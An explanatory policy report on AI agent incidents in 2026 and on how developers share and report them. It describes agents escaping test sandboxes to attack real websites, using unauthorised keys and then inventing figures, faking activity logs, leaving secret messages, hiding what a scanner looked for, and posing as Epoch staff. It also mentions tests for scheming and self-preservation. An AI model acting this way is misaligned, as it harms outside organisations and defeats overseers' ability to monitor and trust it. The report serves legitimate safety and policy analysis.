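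The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected the same but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warned against reading much into the difference, because the three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

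### How long each step took

Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. At least 85 days passed between the earliest incident, in April, and 24 July, when the company identified it, so there was no private lesson to share during that time. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations three days later and told the public three days after that. It had the session records all along, but neither Anthropic nor the outside company running the tests knew about the internet connection. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

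Monitoring caught the British case much sooner. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began a hacking exercise on 25 July. Three days later its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI told the company on 3 August, six days after the detection, and OpenAI published its account the next day. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

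AISI identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving another laboratory's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that the other laboratory's agent had left in public view, so one developer's failure directly contributed to the other's. Neither developer was running the test in which this happened.

In the Australian case, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to public and non-public files on the Medicare portal on 18 June, but the company did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI had identified the breach in August, which means it waited between 10 and 40 days before sending an email to a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, conceded that the notification should have been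 much faster. He also said that some governments expect a thorough analysis first, while others want to hear immediately.

OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki incident until others had. Starting in mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming site. Outside researchers documented the activity, and Reuters reported it in early September, about sixteen weeks after it began. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the edits for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. It did not say when it had learned of the edits.

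OpenAI gave its reasons in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. It had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, so it followed the usual security procedure and went public the day after it made the connection. It classed the wiki edits as misalignment, meaning a model had acted against people's intentions. OpenAI had traditionally treated misalignment as a research matter and reported it in system cards and similar publications. It considered the wiki incident similar to examples it had already shared, and said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such events.

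That distinction did not hold up well. In a statement on 25 September, OpenAI said it had come to believe that the Hugging Face break-in, too, resulted from models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Yet because of how OpenAI had classified the two cases, its competitors had learned about one within a day and the other only after months. Whatever the law required, an engineer at company B who wanted to test an agent for this behaviour would have found both accounts useful in July.

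### What prompted the searches

Anthropic said it began reviewing its own hacking tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, looking for the same failure, a model reaching the internet from an environment that should have been closed. It started the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found all three incidents by the next. This is the kind of shared learning company B would want, because OpenAI had published enough for another developer to know what to look for.

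The lesson was useful even though the causes differed. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. A warning about the flaw alone would not have helped Anthropic, which needed to know that an agent might attack real systems while everyone assumed it was confined.

Anthropic also needed a reason to search on a large scale. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. Routine spot checks are unlikely to find failures this rare, and few companies would go through every record without a specific suspicion.

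The other discoveries came about in different ways. OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that the Hugging Face incident had prompted a broader review of its agents' activity. That review uncovered the Australian breach. According to CTech, the review was already speeding up shortly before Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic does not seem to have prompted it. AISI made its discovery through its own monitoring, while outside researchers and journalists uncovered the wiki case.

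Two days after its article on the wiki, Fortune reported that outside researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to a dozen more websites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July to leave one another useful links. On text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages, some about a task involving cancer statistics from Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single address tens of thousands of times, exposing a user's access key.

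Discoveries of this kind depend on traces that happen to be public, and they often don't reveal which company is responsible. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found that agents made more than 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education's website while looking for school statistics. Other agents searched Canada's national archives for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of their 899 requests probed the site for weaknesses. Mesazhi's *AI tentoi të depërtojë në faqet qeveritare të SHBA-së dhe Kanadasë* reports that the researchers suspected Google's and OpenAI's agents in some cases but could not attribute every case with certainty. If a website's owner cannot tell whose agent is responsible, the developer may never receive the complaint that would start an investigation.

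### One tester, several customers

Anthropic's three incidents all happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that checks models for several developers before release. Anthropic notified Irregular on Monday, 27 July. On Wednesday Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also entered a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Among the incidents of 2026, this was the fastest documented case of a lesson passing from one developer to another. It passed through a shared contractor that could check the records of both companies' tests, which neither company could have done alone.

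In OpenAI's case, as in Anthropic's first incident, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the exercise simulated a dishonest employee trying to get data out of a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name is not already in use, but this time they missed a little-known website. Most models stayed within the simulation. Irregular reported that models left it in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a session. Its monitoring had trouble distinguishing these cases from ordinary exercises because the records of a hacking exercise are full of attacks.

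Irregular said that a few of its customers were involved, and that every later disclosure concerned the issue one customer first made public on 30 July. This makes the failures look less like independent evidence about different developers' models. Anthropic and OpenAI had put their models through the same faulty exercise, and Irregular thought most frontier models could easily break into the website. But the shared exercise explains only part of what happened, because Irregular traced the common issue to a single scenario, and Anthropic's three incidents occurred in three different ones.

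Meta's case may belong with these. Mayagentic, summarising a report in Fortune, says that a Meta model left an outside tester's environment after someone accidentally exposed it to the internet. That fits Irregular's description, but the summary does not name the tester. It dates the case to 6 August, but does not make clear whether that is when the model escaped or when Meta disclosed it. AISI's test was different because AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose.

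A shared tester can warn its own customers quickly but may feel unable to warn anyone else. Irregular waited to publish its account until the customers involved had published theirs, which it said was out of respect for their processes. In the meantime, a testing company with a similar setup but none of the same customers had to rely on Anthropic's post of 30 July. Irregular concluded that organisations need clearer ways to coordinate and share information, and wanted them to agree in advance on how to share session records.

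These are reasons for some caution in describing the incidents as an industry pattern. After the July announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern. By November there were many more cases, involving at least four developers, but one tester's mistake accounted for several of them.

### OpenAI's larger review

The review OpenAI began after the Hugging Face break-in covers about 50 petabytes of data. An AI system flags suspicious material for people to examine, and OpenAI has said the work will take months. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four of them were Australian government bodies and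 that the agents' activity took place during training and testing.

The number of organisations notified is a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's notices covered models that had got round access controls, used exposed passwords or keys, sent improper commands to other people's systems, or reached parts of a system's software meant to be off limits. They also covered "agent spam", in which agents post material that a site's owner has to clean up. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations but leaves them free to come forward. Some of the affected websites belonged to governments, universities and public agencies, partly because models doing research often go to official sources.

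OpenAI understandably withheld names, but other developers do not need them. They would learn more from knowing how many of the incidents fell into each category, what the agents had been asked to do and how many similar tasks had gone without trouble. OpenAI published general descriptions of the categories in September. It also described six cases of misalignment in more detail, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports when OpenAI discovered them. In one case, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used a key it was not authorised to use, failed to get the figures and made some up.

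OpenAI had discovered that case on 25 May, more than three months before publishing it. It now promises to report such cases faster, even before it has fully corrected the behaviour, and says the reports may help other developers find the same problems. The county case would have been useful to company B in June, because its engineers could have tested their own agent by giving it a question with no available answer and leaving an unauthorised key within reach.

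On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the complaint. Most of them had not previously been public. OpenAI rejected the claim that it neglects safety and said that all large AI developers face such risks. No court has ruled on the allegations. If OpenAI is right that the risks are common, details of the incidents that remain private would be even more useful to its competitors.

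Anthropic's first search covered only cybersecurity tests, and the company disclosed further incidents in October. Google confirmed in September that it had had an incident during a test in May.

### Would earlier disclosure have prevented later incidents?

About a month before 27 June, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and communicating through an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI had published this at once and Anthropic had responded as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its April incident around the end of May, about eight weeks sooner. Irregular could have repaired its tests then.

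Any intrusions in those tests during June and July would not have happened. It is impossible to tell from the published accounts how many that would be, because Anthropic dated only its earliest incidents and OpenAI did not date its models' intrusion at Irregular. Anthropic also might not have reacted as strongly to a report of agents misusing the internet as it did to news of a break-in at a well-known company.

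In the British case, it might have helped if Anthropic had shared what it learned a few days sooner. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July, the day before AISI started its exercise. One lesson, which Anthropic published on 30 July, two days after AISI had stopped the exercise, was that its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI later concluded that its failure to tell the agents how they could use the internet may have contributed to what they did. However, AISI went ahead with an open internet connection even though OpenAI's disclosure had been public for four days when the exercise began.

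The case for disclosure is weakest where OpenAI failed to act on what it already knew. The Medicare breach came about three weeks after the internal team's observations. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but those on call decided the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents were so active that they knocked an internal software service offline. OpenAI rebuilt the service by 8 July, withdrew the agents' credentials and tightened access, but the agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face within days.

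Publication in May might have pressured OpenAI to take these signs more seriously, but it would not have told the company anything new. The FAA similarly had reports of close calls before the Washington collision and did not act on them. An exchange between developers helps with faults that someone else has found, but does little for a company whose own staff have seen a fault and misjudged it.

Incidents also continued after the publicity. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, with plans for better containment and monitoring. Less than four weeks later, on 20 September, one of its agents left an environment that should have been cut off from the internet and exchanged messages with an outside chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this escape within about five days, faster than it had before. Exame's *Fora de controle?* (2026) reported the case along with others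 that OpenAI disclosed that week, including one in which research agents had shared links to 53 images from ChatGPT users without authorisation.

The Trajectory Labs test is harder to reconcile with the idea that publicity is enough. In October this testing company told agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist but supposedly came from FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the testers repeatedly told the agents never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' login details and private test records. They shared methods on a message board they had set up.

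Epoch's staff noticed the traffic, set up a decoy and opened a "hotline" where the agents could write to them. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages to the hotline. In some of these they posed as Epoch employees or auditors. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, 13 days after the first attack. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch has not independently confirmed this. Unlike most of the other incidents, this one involved a product already on the market. Google had released the model a week before the attack, and the agents ran with its built-in safeguards on.

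By then, OpenAI had publicly blamed the Hugging Face break-in on an unusual combination of test conditions, the model's persistence and the interaction of several agents. Trajectory Labs created a very similar combination in a test where the agents could reach a live website. It may have been studying those conditions deliberately, in which case the earlier reports may have helped it design the test. But those reports did not lead it to keep the agents away from Epoch.

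The list of later incidents cannot settle the question, because it leaves out incidents that were prevented. Anthropic's search led Irregular to switch off the faulty exercise, which must have stopped further intrusions of the same kind. An earlier warning would probably have stopped some too. The evidence is much weaker for incidents with other causes. AISI had chosen to allow internet access, OpenAI's closed environment failed again in September, and Trajectory Labs urged its agents to continue. A general warning that agents might leave a test was available in all three cases but did not prevent the incidents.

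More detailed lessons about containment and how staff respond to alarms might have helped more, but outsiders had little opportunity to examine the staff response. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the Hugging Face incident without payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies.

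Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside researchers had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 session transcripts. They relied so heavily on AI that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Their work helped explain what the agents had done, but other developers have mainly OpenAI's own account of the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. After the Washington collision, by contrast, the NTSB could examine the FAA's decisions as well as the flight paths.

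## Confidential exchange between AI developers

Anthropic began searching its test records in July 2026 because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Yet the two companies had been able to warn each other privately for more than a year. In March 2025, they and four other companies agreed to exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. According to Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

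### What members may tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that make a model unsafe, insecure or unreliable | A prompt that gets a model past its safeguards |
| Threats | People who try to break into a model or tamper with it, and their methods | Signs that hackers are trying to steal a company's weights |
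| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Skill at cyberattacks, or at acting without supervision |

Only members receive this information. The agreement allows them to share it but does not require them to, and recipients may use it only for safety and security work. Company B could use an account of the password fault to write a test, retrain its agent or improve its monitoring, but not to win over company A's customers.

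The Frontier Model Forum has disclosed little about how members use the agreement. Before members signed it, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. In February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

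A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began pooling their methods of detecting distillation to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. All three companies lose business to copying, so each has a commercial reason to help the others detect it. A company has less reason to report its own agent's misbehaviour, because doing so would embarrass the company and mostly help its competitors.

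The Forum says the exchange has made members' systems safer. However, its public accounts do not include the number of warnings members have sent, how quickly they sent them, or any example of a company finding a fault because another had described it.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In an issue brief of May 2026, the Forum distinguished information sharing from incident response and incident reporting, which people often confuse with it. In the password case, company A's incident response would be to cancel the agent's administrator login, find out what the agent had changed and help the customer restore the settings. Company A would report the incident to a government authority if it met the authority's criteria. Information sharing would mean giving company B the trigger and the test, and receiving similar warnings in return. Company A could do any of these without doing the others.

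The Forum focuses on sharing. In slides for a 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, two days after the brief came out, it told officials that it had no part in compulsory reporting. The brief recommends leaving most near misses to voluntary exchanges, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. It also warns that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a fault creates a legal duty to report it.

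The Forum's members have an interest in this argument, since they would have to file the reports. But the regulator of driverless cars also found that it didn't need reports of the most minor crashes. The argument is weaker in assuming that companies will volunteer what the law doesn't require. Robotaxi companies generally have not, and the Forum has not published any figures on near misses.

### Whether a preview's lessons qualify

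Company A's password fault probably fits the wording of the agreement better than its purpose. An agent that uses any password it finds is insecure, so the fault is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities involve people attacking a model, which did not happen here. The Forum also says the exchange is for managing risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. An altered data job is hardly a risk of that kind. Company A's engineers could reasonably conclude that they are allowed to share the lesson but not expected to.

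Many other lessons from a preview would be further from the agreement's purpose. If an agent tells customers it has finished a job it abandoned halfway, competitors would benefit from knowing what prompted the false claim. But unless the job was dangerous, the failure looks more like a product defect than a threat to the public.

The agent incidents of 2026 fit much better, because an agent that breaks out of a closed environment shows skill at both hacking and acting without supervision. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about eight weeks before the company took public responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could apparently have told the Forum's other members then, but it is not publicly known whether it did. Anthropic started its search only after the public disclosure, so it probably either received no useful warning or did not act on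 one.

### Testing a competitor's model

Companies can also help each other by running their own tests on a competitor's model. If company A ran its planted-password test on company B's agent and passed on the result, company B would learn about the fault without company A having to explain how its own training had gone wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried such an exchange in 2025, when each tested the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. Anthropic put OpenAI's public models in simulated situations, with some external safeguards switched off, and looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI ran its own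 tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most reliably, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule.

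VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models. But in tests for scheming, or secretly working against instructions, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* The average scheming rate across all the models was below 25%, in situations the testers had deliberately made extreme.

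The companies published their results on 27 August 2025, so other developers could learn from them too. But the models were already public when testing began, so the tests could not catch faults before wide release. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 and reported that it did substantially better on flattery and invented facts (OpenAI, 2025), which made the findings about its older models somewhat less useful.

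### The agreement that stalled

The 2025 exercise depended on goodwill that the companies could not count on. Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine. A contract could have made access more dependable, and the companies' lawyers discussed such a contract in 2026.

News of those talks came out on 21 September. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* placed them before the summer's incidents. Mint and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, both relied on that report but appear to have misread it when they said the companies were still negotiating. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a podcast's account that the deal reached the contract stage and was then "abandoned for unknown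 reasons". Neither company is known to have revived it.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the contract, it would have done little for staged rollouts. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says it would have given each company access to the other's commercial models but not unreleased ones. Each company would also have promised not to keep the other's data.

Elon Musk has since proposed that developers test one another's models before release, which would address the first of these limits. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". But Ehsan points out that a tester learns where a competitor's safeguards fail and could use the model's answers for distillation. A warning also creates a legal record. Musk said the liability "would be enormous" if a company released a model after a competitor had warned about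 it.

Fear of liability gives a company that has received a warning a strong reason to fix the fault, but it also gives the company a reason not to ask for warnings. A rule requiring every developer to accept testing would remove that problem. Ehsan wrote the article for investors, and the obstacles it describes are plausible but unproven explanations for the failed deal.

Both companies are now giving more access to outside evaluators, most of which do not sell competing models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will see some unreleased models, along with records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged. Anthropic is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione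 dei modelli Claude*. METR may publish its findings, but Anthropic can ask it to remove certain kinds of information, such as user data and details of a model's design.

METR will therefore work inside both companies and, if its contracts allow, could carry a lesson from one to the other, as Irregular did in July. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the developers still have considerable control over what evaluators examine and what reaches the public. Anthropic chose Accenture, an existing business partner, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that companies in this role should not have other significant business with the developer.

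### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning an organisation to set common safety standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work, but most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
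| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI, on 15 September 2026 |
| The idea came from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body modelled on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator | OpenAI |
| The body will probably be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and open by early 2027, without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| It will write rules for reporting incidents | Unnamed sources |

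Kitson (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that the companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks by mid-September, according to OpenAI's Chris Lehane. No launch of the new body has been confirmed.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a longer account of what The Information's sources said, says the White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

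Those sources expect the authority to support outside testing before release, accredit auditors and decide how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. They have not settled whether it would test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. It is also unclear how the authority would enforce its rules. FINRA, the brokerage regulator, can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and it answers to a federal agency. Without similar backing, the new authority would depend on its members' willingness to comply. INPO's private criticism of nuclear operators was more effective because a federal regulator could shut their plants.

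The authority's remit appears to cover incident reporting but may not extend to sharing incidents between companies. A rule could require company A to describe its password fault within ten days, but company B would not learn of the fault if the report went only to the authority's staff. None of the published accounts specifies who would read the reports. A separate proposal with a similar abbreviation, SAFE, would create an incident exchange modeled on aviation's.

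### What secrecy protects

Some lessons are dangerous to publish. A jailbreak that makes a model give instructions for producing a pathogen works for anyone who reads it until the developer blocks it. In the competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents, attacks on one company's model often worked on others, so publishing such a jailbreak could expose several companies' models. The other companies therefore need to hear about it quickly, and a developer can warn them through a confidential exchange while they work on a defence. Some test data is also dangerous to publish, and the Forum wants to distribute tools that it considers too sensitive to release publicly.

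Confidentiality also helps companies speak frankly. If engineers expect their account of a fault to appear in a lawsuit or a competitor's sales pitch, they will leave out the most awkward details, which may be the most useful ones. NASA protects pilots by removing their names before publishing their reports. This would work less well for an exchange with six members, because the kind of agent described in a report would often let competitors guess which company wrote it.

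Publishing a fault carries less risk of helping attackers when the model misbehaves without being attacked. An attacker might still exploit the password fault by leaving a stolen password where an agent will find it, but company A could fix its agent before publishing the test. Attackers would also gain little if the Forum published how many warnings its members sent each year, how long the warnings took to arrive, and how many led another company to find the same fault.

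Without those figures, outsiders have to take the Forum's word that the exchange works. They cannot tell whether a company that promised to share its lessons is withholding the embarrassing ones. The Forum also has not described anything like INPO's inspections of nuclear plants.

### Who is left out

Secrecy also leaves companies outside the exchange more likely to miss faults. Under the invented figures used earlier, six companies that pooled previews of 1,000 tasks each would have about a 0.2% chance of all missing the password fault. A seventh company working alone would have a 37% chance of missing it.

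Developers that publish their weights especially need early warnings, because they cannot recall a model after release. Meta, which has released open-weight models, is a member, but Cohere and many smaller developers are not. Admitting more companies would make leaks more likely, which is a good reason to restrict access to the most dangerous jailbreaks but not to withhold a test for stray passwords.

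The Standards Authority could repeat this division. Its first round of assessments is expected to leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, though its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. These developers would avoid the cost of assessment at first, but they might have no say in the rules that later bind them.

### The antitrust dispute

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. OpenAI says the companies do not need one. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that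 this could look like "moat digging", or protecting established companies from new competitors.

Whether the companies need a waiver probably depends on what they want to do. Warning one another about faults carries little legal risk if they leave out prices and product plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Forum's members have shared information since 2025 under rules meant to comply with antitrust law. Jointly deciding to delay new models until they pass a common test would be much riskier, because competitors would be agreeing on when to sell their products. OpenAI's position is therefore more convincing for incident sharing than for a coordinated slowdown.

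In a blog post on 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but says the dispute is about who writes them and whose interests they protect. His concern applies most directly to standards, since companies that set the tests could choose ones they can pass cheaply but a smaller competitor cannot.

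Sharing lessons about faults could also strengthen the largest companies if they shared them only with each other, but this problem is easier to fix. The Forum could give Cohere the planted-password test without giving it access to anyone's weights or deciding who should write the industry's standards. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this.

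## Incident reports owed to governments

Frontier Model Forum members can choose whether to warn one another about a fault, but they have less choice about telling governments. California and the European Union already require some incident reports, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In October 2026 the White House also demanded immediate disclosure. Legislators wrote the binding rules mainly to alert officials to serious harm, so the rules cover few of the faults a limited preview is likely to reveal, and other developers receive very little information through them.

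| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Near misses | What other developers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Only some cases of deception | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Only some cases of deception | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2028, and possibly more |
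| EU rules for high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | Left out | Nothing routinely |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The European AI Office | Only as background to a serious incident | Nothing routinely |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | A "control incident" | None | NIST and the NSA | Included | Whatever companies choose to share |

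### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the duty to report falls on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or dies as a result.
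- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

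Company A's password fault is nowhere near this threshold. Nobody was hurt, and the agent did not deceive company A.

Only the clause on deception can require a report before anyone is harmed, so it is the one most likely to apply to early use of a model. For example, while working on a problem inside the company, OpenAI's long-running model disguised what a security scanner was looking for, which looks like deception aimed at a developer's controls. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the law does not define. Outsiders cannot use a public records request to find out whether the company filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

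A report can also be brief. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not ask for the cause, the fix or a test that reproduces the failure. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially.

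SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it deploys a new model, and it can include these in a system card. But the law does not count supplying a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so a developer could run a limited preview of that kind before publishing anything. The document it later publishes need not describe what went wrong in the preview. The duty to report critical safety incidents has no such exception, and it also covers models that a company uses only internally.

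### The Hugging Face breach under state law

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quoted a spokesperson who said SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Most of the definition clearly did not apply. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI also lost control of the agents, but nobody was injured.

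The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers. If the evaluation was designed to measure hacking and not deception of OpenAI, the exception for evaluations might not apply. California would then have had to decide whether the faked logs showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow's conclusion is defensible because the law gives little guidance on that point, but a stricter official could have disagreed.

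Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Mission Local reported that the law did not cover the later disclosures from Anthropic and Meta or the German wiki incident either.

A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. However, the law has California's Department of Technology review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year, which determine who has to report. The department does not have to consider what counts as a critical safety incident.

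New York's law would probably have led to the same result if it had been in force. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so a shorter deadline would not have mattered.

### New York's shorter deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, wherever the company is headquartered, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains.

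Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it determines that one has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. But neither state's deadline starts before the company discovers something. Anthropic's earliest intrusion during testing went unnoticed for at least 85 days, and a 72-hour rule would not have shortened that period.

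If a large developer fails to report, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that the law gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

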